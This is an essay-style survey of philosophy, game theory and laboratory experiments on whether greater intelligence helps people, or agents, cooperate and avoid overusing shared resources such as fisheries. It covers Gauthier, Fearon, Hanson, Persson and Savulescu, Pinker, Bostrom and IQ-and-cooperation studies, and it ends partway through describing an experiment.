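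In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser cheats whenever she can gain by it. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too, even when she could gain by cheating them, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier argued that a self-interested person should choose to become a constrained maximiser if people can read each other's dispositions well enough. His argument does not require the players to be alike.

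How well constrained maximisers must recognise each other and spot cheats depends on the payoffs. Suppose they make up half the population and recognise each other 80 per cent of the time, and a straightforward maximiser fools one of them 20 per cent of the time. With the usual payoffs, constrained maximisers average 1.7 points and straightforward maximisers 1.4, so it is better to be a constrained maximiser, as Gauthier advises. But if straightforward maximisers succeed 40 per cent of the time, the averages are 1.6 and 1.8, and cheating is the better strategy. Greater social intelligence therefore helps cooperation only if it improves people's ability to spot cheats more than it improves cheats' ability to hide.

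Game theorists such as Ken Binmore have objected that Gauthier assumes the commitment he needs to explain. Once a constrained maximiser has convinced the other player that she will cooperate, she would do better by defecting, so a self-interested person who was still free to defect would do so. If she isn't free to defect, she has already made a binding commitment, and nobody disputes that such commitments can make cooperation rational.

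The economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, as Bharadwaj and colleagues explain it, replaces the question that players usually ask. Instead of asking what is best for them given what others do, players ask which action they would like everyone to take. In the Montpellier game, if all four players take *y* tokens, each earns

3*y* − 0.01875(4*y*)² = 3*y* − 0.3*y*².

This is highest at *y* = 5, so taking 5 tokens is the Kantian equilibrium. It is also the best the group can do with equal shares. But a player who asks the usual question will still take 10. Standard theorists would therefore say that 5 is not an equilibrium among people who care only about their earnings, and that those who choose it must have other motives, such as fairness.

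This simple version of Kantian equilibrium also requires a symmetric game, in which the players have the same options and swapping their actions swaps their payoffs. Fishers with boats of different sizes, for example, have no single action to recommend to everyone.

Bharadwaj and his co-authors built the idea into a learning algorithm whose agents learn only from rounds in which all of them did the same thing. An agent therefore never learns what it could earn by exploiting the others. In the GovSim fishery, up to 200 such agents sustained the fish stock with equal catches, and the comparison algorithms did worse. The authors acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to defection. They showed that designers can make agents cooperate by giving them all the same rule, but not that intelligence makes agents cooperative.

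### How able bargainers can still fail

Most proposals for binding agreements assume that the parties know what each can gain and lose. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) studied what happens when they lack this knowledge, asking why rational states ever go to war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree beforehand on the division the war would produce.

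Suppose two countries dispute a fishing ground worth 100. The stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning it in a war that would cost each country 10. Fighting is then worth 50 to the stronger country and 30 to the weaker, and any deal that gives the stronger between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war.

Now suppose the stronger country has secretly improved its navy, and its real chance of winning is 85 per cent. It will not accept less than 75. Its rival still believes the old figure and will not concede more than 70, so they fight, although both would prefer many possible divisions to war if they knew the truth. Announcing the new figure doesn't help, because a country with a 60 per cent chance would make the same announcement to get a better deal. Fearon concluded that private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it can lead even rational leaders to war. He stressed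 that the parties' own incentives stop them from sharing what they know, so this is more than miscalculation from poor information. Countries negotiating catch limits have a similar reason to exaggerate how ready they are to walk away.

Greater intelligence may make the parties better at both bluffing and detecting bluffs. A way to prove their claims would help. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends program equilibrium to players with private information. It lets each player's program decide what to disclose, as well as how to act, conditional on the other players' programs. A country could then reveal the state of its navy without giving its rival a one-sided advantage.

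Fearon's other main explanation is that a state may have an incentive to break a deal later, so its rival won't trust the deal now. Contracts and programs address this problem directly, if something makes them binding. (He also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, but found this less convincing because states can usually compensate each other or take turns.)

The ability to make binding commitments creates its own danger when both sides commit before either learns what the other has done. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to back down. *The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, applies theories of costly conflict between fully rational actors to topics that include such strategic pre-commitment.

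For example, two countries may share a fishery with a sustainable catch of 100 tons. If neither commits in advance, they agree on 50 each. If only one commits to taking 60, the other has to accept 40. If both do, the talks collapse and a fish war leaves each with 20. In one equilibrium, each country commits with probability one third, so the talks collapse one time in nine. On average each country gets about 46.7 tons, less than the 50 it would get if neither could commit, even though neither has reasoned badly. More capable agents might read each other's commitments before making their own, but an agent that expects its rival to give way may still prefer to move first.

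### Agreement among many

Coase listed the work that bargaining takes: finding the people to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up the contract, and checking that everyone keeps to it. People will reach an agreement only if its benefits outweigh this work. In the five-user lake, the contract saves the users about 33 tons in total. If arranging and policing it uses up more than that, they will do better without it.

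These costs tend to rise with the number of users. Five users form 10 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. At least one refusal also becomes more likely. If an agreement needs everyone's signature and each user independently has a 99 per cent chance of signing, five users will all sign 95 per cent of the time, but a hundred will do so only 37 per cent of the time. Dropping the unanimity requirement makes agreement easier, but gives users a reason to stay out and benefit from the signers' restraint.

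Coase thought that other arrangements would sometimes be cheaper. One firm could buy up all the land and decide where the cattle go. A government could impose rules, which he considered most likely to be worthwhile when many people are involved, as with factory smoke. But governments are also expensive, they make mistakes, and politics influences their rules. He wrote that the cheapest course is sometimes to put up with the harm.

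Greater intelligence could reduce several of these costs. More capable agents should draft contracts faster and find cheaper ways to count fish. Agreements that now cost more than they save would then become worthwhile, which is a good argument for the modest version of the safeguard claim. But more capable users could also find cheaper ways to hide a catch from inspectors, so enforcement costs might rise or fall.

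### A race for the stars

Hanson (1998) considered a commons where almost none of these remedies are available in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Colonists spread through space by launching small ships, called seeds, towards oases such as stars. A seed that lands on an unoccupied oasis founds a colony, which grows for a while and then launches its own seeds. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so each belongs to whoever gets there first.

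If one in *A* seeds survives the journey on average, a colony that launches *N* seeds founds an average of *N*/*A* new colonies. Suppose the oases are 10 light-years apart, the journey takes 100 years, and *A* is 1,000. Patient colonists wait 100 years at each oasis, then launch 4,000 seeds and found four new colonies on average. Hasty colonists leave after 60 years with only 1,100 seeds and found an average of 1.1. But the hasty colonists spread faster, advancing 10 light-years every 160 years rather than every 200. After 16,000 years, they are 1,000 light-years out and the patient colonists 800. A single hasty colony would by then have nearly 14,000 descendant colonies at the front, and the best oases would be taken before the patient colonists arrived.

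The same thing then happens to the hasty colonists. As long as a colony at the front founds more than one successor on average, a variant that leaves a little sooner or flies a little faster can pull ahead without dying out. The process stops only when *N* equals *A*. At that point, just one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to found a colony, and the resources that went into the rest are lost. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists likewise leave behind resources that can't support fast growth, because using them isn't worth the time.

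This can happen without stupidity or ordinary impatience. Hanson's colonists choose strategically when to leave, how fast to travel and where to land. In the steady wave of expansion he analyses, they are infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep up with the wave. Colonists who would rather stay and build something lasting may be just as intelligent, but selection acts on what colonists want, so their descendants are not at the front.

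No direct evidence supports the argument. Hanson offered it partly to explain how colonists could once have passed through our part of the universe and left it looking empty, but he acknowledges that it would also look empty if almost no star system ever produces colonists. In his model, the journeys are short and there are many generations, which gives selection time to work. *Space races* suggests that competition among colonists might lead to different behaviour if they instead travel very long distances in a few generations.

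Enforceable property rights would remove the reason for the race. If each oasis already had an owner whose claim held regardless of who arrived first, colonists would gain nothing from a faster ship and could spend their resources on something else. Hanson assumed no such rights because they seem especially hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He left property rights and other forms of coordination to later work. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that our descendants' behaviour would depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

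Bostrom lists this race among the problems a singleton could solve. It could decide who settles where, limit what colonists spend on speed, and stop them from breaking away. The singleton would have to exist before the first independent colonists left, because no later authority could easily catch ships already travelling close to the speed of light.

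## Whether raising intelligence would protect the long-term future

Hanson wanted to explain why the universe looks empty. A few years earlier, the biologist Ernst Mayr had argued that intelligent species are probably very rare, and later writers turned his argument into a warning that intelligence destroys the species that have it. Philosophers have a similar worry about humans, that more intelligent people would build more dangerous technology without becoming any better at using it responsibly.

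### Intelligence as a "lethal mutation"

Mayr made his case in an exchange with the astronomer Carl Sagan about whether to search for radio signals from other planets (Mayr and Sagan, 1996, *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*). He guessed that as many as 50 billion species have lived on Earth, and that only one became intelligent enough to found a civilisation. He suggested that either natural selection does not favour high intelligence, or high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire, partly because brains use so much energy. Sagan replied that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid." Mayr rejected this because, if being smart were better, many lineages on Earth should have become highly intelligent, and only one did.

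Sagan also accused Mayr of being inconsistent. Earth produced a technological species with about 5 billion years of evolution still to come, so if Earth is typical, other planets with life should do the same long before their stars die. Mayr could object that nobody can generalise from one planet, but then he could not apply his own figure of one species in 50 billion to other planets either.

Mayr and Sagan mostly disputed how often intelligence evolves, not how long an intelligent species lasts. Mayr asserted that civilisations are short-lived but gave no argument for it. Sagan argued only that any civilisation that lasts must learn to deflect asteroids and comets. He put the chance that an impact will destroy civilisation in the next century at about 1 in 2,000. At that rate, a civilisation that could not deflect them would survive for about 200,000 years on average, if nothing else destroyed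 it first. Intelligence does protect a species from this threat, but a single country with good enough rockets could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Saving a shared fishery is different because no country can do it alone if the others keep overfishing.

The linguist Noam Chomsky restated Mayr's argument more gloomily. In *Human intelligence and the environment* (Chomsky, 2010), a talk mainly about climate change, he said Mayr had basically argued that intelligence is "a kind of lethal mutation", since bacteria and beetles thrive while the more intelligent animals are much scarcer. The phrase appears to be Chomsky's paraphrase. It is not in the exchange with Sagan, and Chomsky introduces it with "in other words" in a later essay, *Prospects for Survival*. Some later writing, such as Resilience's *Are we too smart for our own good?* (2025), attributes it to Mayr himself. Chomsky also repeated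 Mayr's estimate that the average species lasts about 100,000 years, and suggested that humans may have outlived their allotted time.

The fact that there are more species of beetles than of apes doesn't show that intelligence shortens a species' life. To show that, we would have to compare how long intelligent and unintelligent species last, and the only highly intelligent species is still alive. A species also isn't due to die out when it reaches the average lifespan. If species face the same risk of extinction every year and last 100,000 years on average, one that has already lasted 200,000 years will last another 100,000 on average. Mayr himself mentioned that the widespread, populous species whose fossils people usually find lasted millions of years, and humans are now such a species.

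Those longer lifespans aren't reassuring either, because none of those species had nuclear weapons, which humans have had for about eighty years. If the risk of a war that ended civilisation were 1 per cent a year, humans would still have a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for eighty years, so having survived this long is weak evidence that the risk is lower. Centauri Dreams' *A SETI Reality Check* (2020) argues that no one can conclude from Earth's history that intelligence helps a species survive, which is a more defensible claim than Chomsky's.

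### Persson and Savulescu's argument

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu gave a more specific reason for concern in a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*. Cognitive enhancement means improving abilities such as memory and reasoning, for example with drugs or genetic changes. The philosopher John Harris, their most persistent critic, quotes the paper's five main claims in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). In brief, they are:

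1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows ever smaller groups to harm millions of people, for example with biological weapons.
3. In a population as large as Earth's, a few people are bound to want to do this, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can bring about such a large moral improvement now, or is likely to soon.
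5. Scientific progress is therefore "in one respect for the worse", and cognitive enhancement makes this worse until effective moral enhancement is available.

By moral enhancement they mean strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, by biological means as well as by education.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third claims. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon that could end civilisation. If 1,000 people can make such a weapon, the chance that at least one of them would use it is 0.1 per cent. If a million people can make it, the chance rises to 63 per cent, even though the proportion of people willing to use it is the same.

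In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu argue that human morality has not kept up because evolution fitted people's moral feelings to earlier conditions. For most of their history, people lived in small groups, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Philosophy Now's *Moral Enhancement*, a popular version of the argument, adds that people give little weight to the distant future, sympathize with only a few others, and feel less responsible for harm they do as part of a large group.

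Their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) applies this to climate change, which it describes as a tragedy of the commons caused by "the selfish and short-sighted behaviour of masses of people", without anyone needing to be malicious. Technology contributed by raising living standards and allowing the population to grow, so people now burn far more fuel.

Moral enhancement would have to achieve much more to protect against weapons than to reduce climate change. If a million people could make a weapon capable of causing disaster, and enhancement cut the share willing to use it from one in a million to one in ten million, the chance of disaster would still be about 10 per cent. Even a partial improvement would help with climate change, since every ton of carbon dioxide that people don't emit reduces the warming a little.

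### What the critics deny

Harris rejects the first claim, that harming people is easier than helping them. He points out that in 2009 a passenger saved 290 people on an airliner by overpowering a man trying to blow it up, which took no longer than a mass shooting, and that vaccines have saved millions of lives. Persson and Savulescu reply that people can save lives only when lives are in danger, whereas most drivers could kill several pedestrians on any day they chose. They add that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year worldwide campaign, while terrorists could spread it again much faster by releasing the virus at major airports. But even if harm is generally easier, the danger from more science depends on whether it improves weapons faster than defences, and neither side shows whether it does.

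Harris accepts the fourth claim but denies that the fifth follows. He argues that holding back cognitive enhancement would cause deaths every day by delaying cures and other discoveries. He adds that moral enhancement would do nothing about asteroids or new diseases, and little about accidents caused by incompetence. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, disputes the same step. She points out that people may need faster scientific progress to develop moral enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, also argue that delay would threaten the moral enhancement Persson and Savulescu want.

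The two sides disagree less about policy than they seem to. Persson and Savulescu do not want to halt cognitive enhancement, and they accept that moral enhancement may depend on it. They want some of the research that it speeds up to go into moral enhancement. However, they think technological progress has been for the worse overall since about the mid-twentieth century, and will remain so until people can handle its most destructive products responsibly.

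Persson and Savulescu disagree with Harris more deeply about whether better thinking makes people morally better. Harris says it does. He argues that racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs, which evidence and argument can correct, and he credits education, public disapproval and laws with greatly reducing it over the past century. Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps, but they say that knowing racism is false does not remove people's hostility to outsiders, which can erupt again when resources are scarce. They cite Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Carter and Gordon (2014), in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, question whether the two kinds of enhancement are separate, because they think making someone a better thinker already involves promoting certain moral goods.

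Harris's argument covers only some of the reasons people overuse a commons. Education can correct a fisher who believes, as Grotius did, that the sea is inexhaustible, but not one who knows how much damage an extra catch will do and takes it anyway. Harris lists climate change with asteroids and disease as dangers that malice does not cause, and concludes that moral enhancement wouldn't help with them. He overlooks that people can be selfish without malice, and selfishness is what Persson and Savulescu blame.

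### Pinker on reasoning and the circle of concern

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that reasoning improves how people treat each other and has helped make the world less violent. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about 3 points a decade through much of the twentieth century, mostly because people got better at abstract reasoning. Pinker thinks the same skill helps people look at a conflict from outside their own position. For example, someone who objects to being robbed because it hurts him can't consistently rob others, since it would hurt them too.

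People who reason well can also treat violence as a problem to solve. Two villages that raid each other would both gain from a truce, but neither can safely stop first. Once they understand this, they can look for a solution, such as a treaty or a court that both will obey. Pinker also cites experiments in which people with higher test scores cooperated more. If he is right, greater intelligence improves both people's aims and their ability to coordinate.

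Pinker's argument that reason leads people to good aims requires that they care about their own well-being and live among others who can affect them and argue with them. The present users of a lake meet both conditions, but the people who will need it in 200 years cannot affect them or argue with them. A consistent reasoner may still decide that people matter no less for being born later, but nobody will make life difficult for someone who ignores that conclusion.

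Pinker calculates that if twentieth-century wars had killed the same share of people as wars do in a typical tribal society, 2 billion would have died instead of 100 million. Persson and Savulescu accept that violence has declined, but point out that weapons have become much more powerful. If wars became half as frequent and ten times as deadly, they would kill five times as many people. The historical trend also gives little support to the claim that greater intelligence would protect shared resources, since carbon dioxide emissions rose steeply in the same century as test scores. This doesn't prove that better reasoning caused the emissions, but decades of rising scores were not enough to prevent them.

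### Time or insight

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered what would happen if cognitive enhancement sped up technological progress in general. Dangerous inventions would arrive sooner, but so would ideas for dealing with them. People would be safer if preparing for those inventions depends more on insight than on time.

Suppose people are going to invent a weapon that would make every later war a threat to humanity's survival. Countries would have to learn to live in peace before then, which may take generations of experience and building institutions. If greater intelligence brings the weapon closer without speeding up that learning much, countries will have less time to prepare. For example, if the institutions take 30 years to build with or without enhancement, countries will be ready for a weapon that is 40 years away, but not if enhancement brings it forward to 20 years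 from now.

Bostrom thought that keeping machines much more intelligent than people under human control would require foresight and theory, because people might not get a second chance if the first attempt failed. More intelligent people would have less time to prepare, but they would get more done in that time and be more likely to see the need to prepare. He tentatively concluded that cognitive enhancement would be desirable for dealing with this danger and others that call for abstract reasoning more than slow adaptation.

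He also considered dangers that exist all the time, such as asteroids. Faster progress reduces the risk from these by shortening the time before people can defend themselves.

Estimating a fish stock or designing a cleaner power station depends mostly on insight. But people who share a resource also have to learn from experience whom they can trust and which rules work, which takes time. If greater intelligence speeds up advances in fishing technology more than it speeds up this learning, a fishery may collapse before its users have agreed on a quota.

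### Good aims and coordination

Even if everyone's aims also improved, people could still ruin the resources they share, because people who want a good outcome may be unable to bring it about together.

*Unfit for the Future* describes herdsmen whose pasture will survive only if almost all of them reduce their grazing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 herdsmen, at least 90 must cut their herds, and each cut costs its owner £100. Saving the pasture is worth £500 to each herdsman, or £50,000 in total. A selfish herdsman will cut his herd only if he thinks the chance that his cut will be decisive is above 1 in 5. An altruist who cares equally about everyone will do it if the chance is above 1 in 500, so altruism helps a great deal. But if each altruist expects only a few others to cut their herds, the chance of being decisive is practically zero, and even a village of altruists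 will let the pasture fail. They could avoid this by talking to each other, since none of them has a reason to lie about what they will do. Selfish herdsmen would find this harder, because each would want to be one of the ten who don't have to cut.

Persson and Savulescu make a stronger claim about very large groups. They argue that when one person's effect is negligible, even an altruist has no reason to hold back, and only a sense of fairness towards those who hold back can motivate restraint. This is doubtful, because effects too small for anyone to notice can add up to serious harm, as the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If a million people shared a much larger version of the five-user lake, a user who took an extra 5 tons once would reduce each person's catch by only 5 grams a month. The total loss would still be 5 tons a month, which an altruist has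 good reason to avoid causing. If Parfit is right, greater altruism would do more for the climate than Persson and Savulescu's account implies.

Even people who care about the damage may be unable to act on it in their jobs. Chomsky says that the heads of large companies know climate change threatens their own grandchildren. But a manager who gave up profit to protect the climate would be replaced by someone who didn't, or the company would lose out to its competitors. A morally enhanced manager would face the same pressures. This weakens Chomsky's own talk of a lethal mutation, because he attributes the damage to how institutions reward people, and institutions can change. He credits financial regulation with preventing crises for several decades after the 1930s, and in *Prospects for Survival* he calls a functioning democracy the best defence against both nuclear weapons and environmental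 disaster.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell also put more faith in institutions. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that people tend to care about strangers when they feel safe and to stop when they face threats such as disease or conflict between groups. They therefore reject the view that evolution has fixed people's concern narrowly on their own group. Institutions that keep people safe could widen that concern without changing human biology.

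Persson and Savulescu doubt that democracies will adopt the institutions they need. BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* reports that they think democracy, as things stand, is more likely to end history through its own failure. But voting for a rule requires less virtue than obeying one that nobody enforces. In the village, a law requiring everyone to cut their herds would leave each herdsman £400 better off, so even selfish herdsmen should vote for it. A binding law is designed for the kind of problem that *Climate Change – The Hardest Moral Challenge?* describes, in which people can broadly agree on what they ought to do but too few of them do it.

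Selfish voters would no longer support the law if the pasture will fail only after they are dead. Each would pay £100 and get nothing back, however well they understood the problem and however easily they could enforce the law. Voters have to care about people who are not yet born in order to protect them, so Persson and Savulescu's doubts about human concern are much harder to answer in this case.

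## Experiments that measure the players' intelligence

Researchers can't easily tell from history whether better reasoning improves people's behaviour, because too many other things change at the same time. In a laboratory, they can give everyone the same payoffs and compare players with different test scores. Most of these experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a few use a shared resource. They test how people treat others who can respond to them, so they cannot establish whether intelligent people care about those not yet born.

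### Schools and groups with higher scores

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) combined the results of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for each additional 100 points in their school's average score on the SAT, an American college entrance test.

School averages are a poor substitute for the players' own scores. The students who took part may not have been typical of their school, and schools with high averages differ from others in many ways. Their students may be richer, for example, or more likely to meet again after the experiment. Even if intelligence explains the result, the comparison can't show whether intelligent people cooperate more or whether everyone cooperates more when the people around them are intelligent.

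In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave students at the University of Warwick Raven's test, in which they picked the piece that completes a pattern. The students came back two days later to play. The researchers put the higher scorers in some sessions and the lower scorers in others, without telling them why. When the researchers later asked roughly 100 of the students how they had been grouped, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

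In each session, students played one repeated prisoner's dilemma after another for 45 minutes, each time with a new partner from the same session. In each round, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other 12. After every round, the game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing.

The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often in their first five matches. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40 per cent in the lower-scoring ones. All the players were university students, so even the lower scores were probably not low for the general population.

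The higher scorers' cooperation depended on the incentives. When Proto and colleagues reduced the continuation probability to 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both kinds of group, except in one higher-scoring session where it rose. In theory, cooperation could have been an equilibrium in both versions, since the minimum continuation probability needed with these payoffs is only (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08. But trusting a stranger is riskier when the match is likely to be shorter.

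Suppose each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects. If the continuation probability is 75 per cent, a player does better to start by cooperating when the chance that the partner will do the same is at least 16 per cent. If the continuation probability is 50 per cent, that chance must be at least 38 per cent. In the shorter matches, higher scorers who cooperated conditionally earned about as much as those who always defected, so higher scorers had little reason to prefer cooperation.

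### Small lapses with large effects

Much of the gap in the longer matches arose because players in the lower-scoring groups more often defected right after a round in which both had cooperated. Such a defection gains the player 2 points immediately, but if the partner responds by defecting for the rest of the match, the player loses 23 points in every later round, of which there are three on average. Proto and colleagues therefore count these defections as errors and compare them to what psychologists call goal neglect, when someone can state a rule but fails to apply it.

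A small difference in how often players lapse can have a large effect on how long cooperation lasts. Suppose each player cooperates again 95 per cent of the time after a round of mutual cooperation. Two such players have a 74 per cent chance of getting through the next three rounds without a lapse. If each cooperates again 85 per cent of the time, their chance is 38 per cent.

The researchers tested this explanation with three other repeated games. In the stag hunt, players earn the most when both choose "stag", and neither can gain by switching to "hare" alone. In the battle of the sexes, they do best by taking turns getting the larger payoff. The last game adds a compromise that gives each player 48 points, but either can get 52 by breaking it.

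| Game | Immediate gain from breaking the best shared pattern | Did higher-scoring groups do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 points | Yes |
| Battle of the sexes with a compromise | 4 points | Yes |
| Stag hunt | None | No |
| Battle of the sexes | None | Hardly, though they settled into taking turns a little faster |

Higher scores made a clear difference only where players could gain now but lose later as a result. Fishers face the same temptation to overfish, so this is some of the best evidence for the modest version of the safeguard claim. However, the researchers could not assign intelligence at random, and people who do well on tests may also differ in unmeasured ways. The higher- and lower-scoring groups did at least give similar answers when asked whether they had cooperated because it felt right.

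Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, had a less lasting effect than intelligence. When Proto and colleagues grouped students by this trait, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 per cent more at first, but most of the difference disappeared as the other groups learned that cooperation benefited them. Groups high in conscientiousness cooperated less, apparently because the trait includes caution, and cautious players avoid the risk of cooperating alone. Altruism may still matter in a real commons, because selfish users of a large fishery often lack the good reason to cooperate that selfish players had in this game once they understood it.

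### The company a player keeps

In sessions that mixed higher and lower scorers, cooperation rose over time in both groups, although the higher scorers always cooperated more. In sessions with only lower scorers, cooperation was about 14 per cent lower than in the mixed sessions, so each player earned about 3.5 fewer points a round. Sessions with only higher scorers did not differ significantly from the mixed ones. Separating people by ability therefore harmed the lower scorers without clearly helping the higher scorers.

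Proto and colleagues suggest that the higher scorers taught the others to cooperate. In the separate sessions, higher scorers were, if anything, more likely to respond to defection by defecting, which teaches a partner that defection is unprofitable. The higher scorers don't seem to have exploited the lower scorers in the mixed sessions, because the two halves' earnings converged over time.

How much a player could earn depended heavily on the group. After equal numbers of rounds, players in the higher-scoring groups earned an average of about 39.9 points a round. The researchers estimate that even the best strategy would have earned only 36.8 points a round in the lower-scoring groups.

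*Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2014) reports an experiment in which 167 students at George Mason University in Virginia each played ten rounds with the same partner. A student's own Raven's score did not predict how often they cooperated, but the pair's average score did predict how often both cooperated in the same round. Both cooperated in 22 per cent of rounds overall. The predicted figure was 32 per cent for two players who each scored one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than about five in six of the others.

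The authors suggest that the link between intelligence and cooperation may appear only at the level of the pair. This reading may be too strong, because their estimate for individuals was also positive but very imprecise, so they cannot rule out a modest individual effect. The pair's average score would also naturally be the better predictor, because mutual cooperation lasts only as long as neither player breaks it, and one player's score gives no information about how reliable the other is.

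As at Warwick, scores did not affect players' first moves. But when both players had cooperated in the first round, higher scorers were more likely to cooperate again in the second. Estimates of this effect range from 11 to 28 percentage points per standard deviation, but they come from only 51 cases.

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also review two older experiments on pairs. Terhune (1974) found a correlation of only 0.1 between a pair's average score and mutual cooperation over 150 rounds, which could easily be chance. Segal and Hershberger (1999) found a correlation of 0.31 among twins who knew they were playing against each other. Twins have more reasons to cooperate than strangers do, so that result may not apply to most users of a shared resource.

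### When better reasoning favours defection

Of the students at George Mason, 52 per cent cooperated in the first round and 23 per cent in the last. They knew that there would be exactly ten rounds, so by backward induction they should never have cooperated. The higher-scoring pairs cooperated more, so moderately better reasoning evidently does not have the same effect as perfect reasoning.

Experiments that occupy part of the players' attention support the same conclusion. Milinski and Wedekind (1998) interrupted a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a memory game. Players then remembered earlier rounds less well, and fewer used a strategy that takes account of what both players did in the previous round. Those who used it cooperated more and earned more.

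Duffy and Smith (2012) had groups of four play a repeated game while remembering a number with either two digits or seven. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues summarise the results as limited evidence that players with the shorter number cooperated more in the early rounds and then moved faster towards joint defection in the last five. If this is right, spare mental capacity helps people to cooperate while they can still benefit from it in later rounds, and to notice when the game is about to end. The experimenters decided who had the harder memory task, so differences in schooling or family background are a less likely explanation than in studies of test scores, but they ran the game only 15 times.

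The evidence from public goods games is mixed. In these games, players decide how much money to put into a common fund that benefits all of them. Mekvabishvili's *Intelligence and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments* reports that in a 20-round game, more intelligent players contributed less and expected others to contribute less. The pattern disappeared when some players started with more money than others. By contrast, Putterman and colleagues (2011) found that more intelligent students at Brown University contributed more in the first four rounds of a 24-round game.

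In a game with only one round, defection always earns more, so one might expect more intelligent players to defect more often. Burks and colleagues (2009) tested trainee truck drivers in a one-round game in which one player moves first. Each player starts with $5. The first player sends all or none of it to the second, who then chooses how much of their own $5 to send back. The experimenter doubles any money sent. If both send everything, each ends up with $10 instead of $5.

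A selfish second player would send nothing back, and a first player who foresaw this would also send nothing. Yet trainees with higher scores were more likely to send their money. As second players, they also returned more to partners who had sent them money and less to partners who had not. Two similar experiments that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe found weak or no links between intelligence and either kind of behaviour. These results don't support the idea that cleverer people generally defect in one-shot games.

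### The dispute over time pressure

Some psychologists have studied how reasoning affects cooperation by limiting the time people have to think. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) argued that people's first impulse is to cooperate, because cooperating usually benefits them in everyday life, and that with more time they notice that a one-shot game is different and become more selfish. Cone and Rand (2014) also found more cooperation under time pressure in dilemmas presented as competitions. Baggio and colleagues cite that result to support their view that general intelligence can encourage selfishness.

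However, the effect is in doubt. In 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues published results from 21 laboratories that had repeated one of the 2012 experiments. Players who had to decide quickly contributed 0.37 percentage points less to a common fund than those who had to wait. In the original experiment, the hurried players had contributed 8.6 points more.

The replication found a difference of about 10 points, in the same direction as the original study, when the analysts left out everyone who had broken the time limits. But this excluded about two thirds of the players who were supposed to decide quickly. The rest may have been more cooperative to begin with, or may have understood the game sooner, so comparing them with players who had to wait is not a fair test.

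A reliable effect of time pressure would show how similar people decide when they have less time to think. It would not show that intelligent people are more selfish, since an intelligent person may simply need less time to reach the same conclusion.

Quick cooperation can also be a learned habit. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2014) report in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, an early version of the Warwick study, that higher scorers came to choose cooperation almost immediately but took longer to choose defection. Lower scorers showed no such difference in decision time. In the higher-scoring groups, cooperation had become the default because it had worked in earlier rounds.

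### Intelligence and patience

More intelligent people might also protect a resource because they are more patient. Shamosh and Gray (2008) combined 24 studies of intelligence and delay discounting, the tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. More intelligent people tended to discount delayed rewards less, with a correlation of −0.23.

This relationship is modest. Even if intelligence causes all of it, raising an average person's intelligence by one standard deviation would make them more patient than about 59 per cent of people, instead of 50 per cent. If most users of a fishery are far less patient than they would need to be to limit their catch, such a change would persuade few of them to do so.

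Al-Ubaydli and colleagues measured patience by offering students $10 the next day or a larger amount a week later. The correlation between patience and Raven's scores was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero in their sample. A pair's average patience also did not predict how often both players cooperated.

That is not surprising, since the game's rewards did not depend on waiting. A player who gave up 50 cents in one round could earn it back within minutes. In laboratory games, the continuation probability represents the future, and it is the same for patient and impatient players. In a real fishery, someone who gives up fish this year may wait several years for the benefit. Laboratory games therefore leave out one way intelligence might help a fishery, though the correlation that Shamosh and Gray found suggests that this benefit would be small.

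### A resource that changes without warning

Baggio and colleagues used a game in which players can use up a shared stock, which is impossible in the prisoner's dilemma. Four anonymous students collected tokens from a shared grid of 20 by 20 squares and earned 2 cents for each token. The tokens grew back at a rate that depended on how many were left. If a group collected them all too early, it had none to collect for the rest of the round.

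Each group played six rounds of 180 seconds, and its members could exchange messages before each round. After the third round, the researchers halved the rate at which tokens grew back for some groups and doubled it for others. They did not tell the players about the change or the number of rounds.

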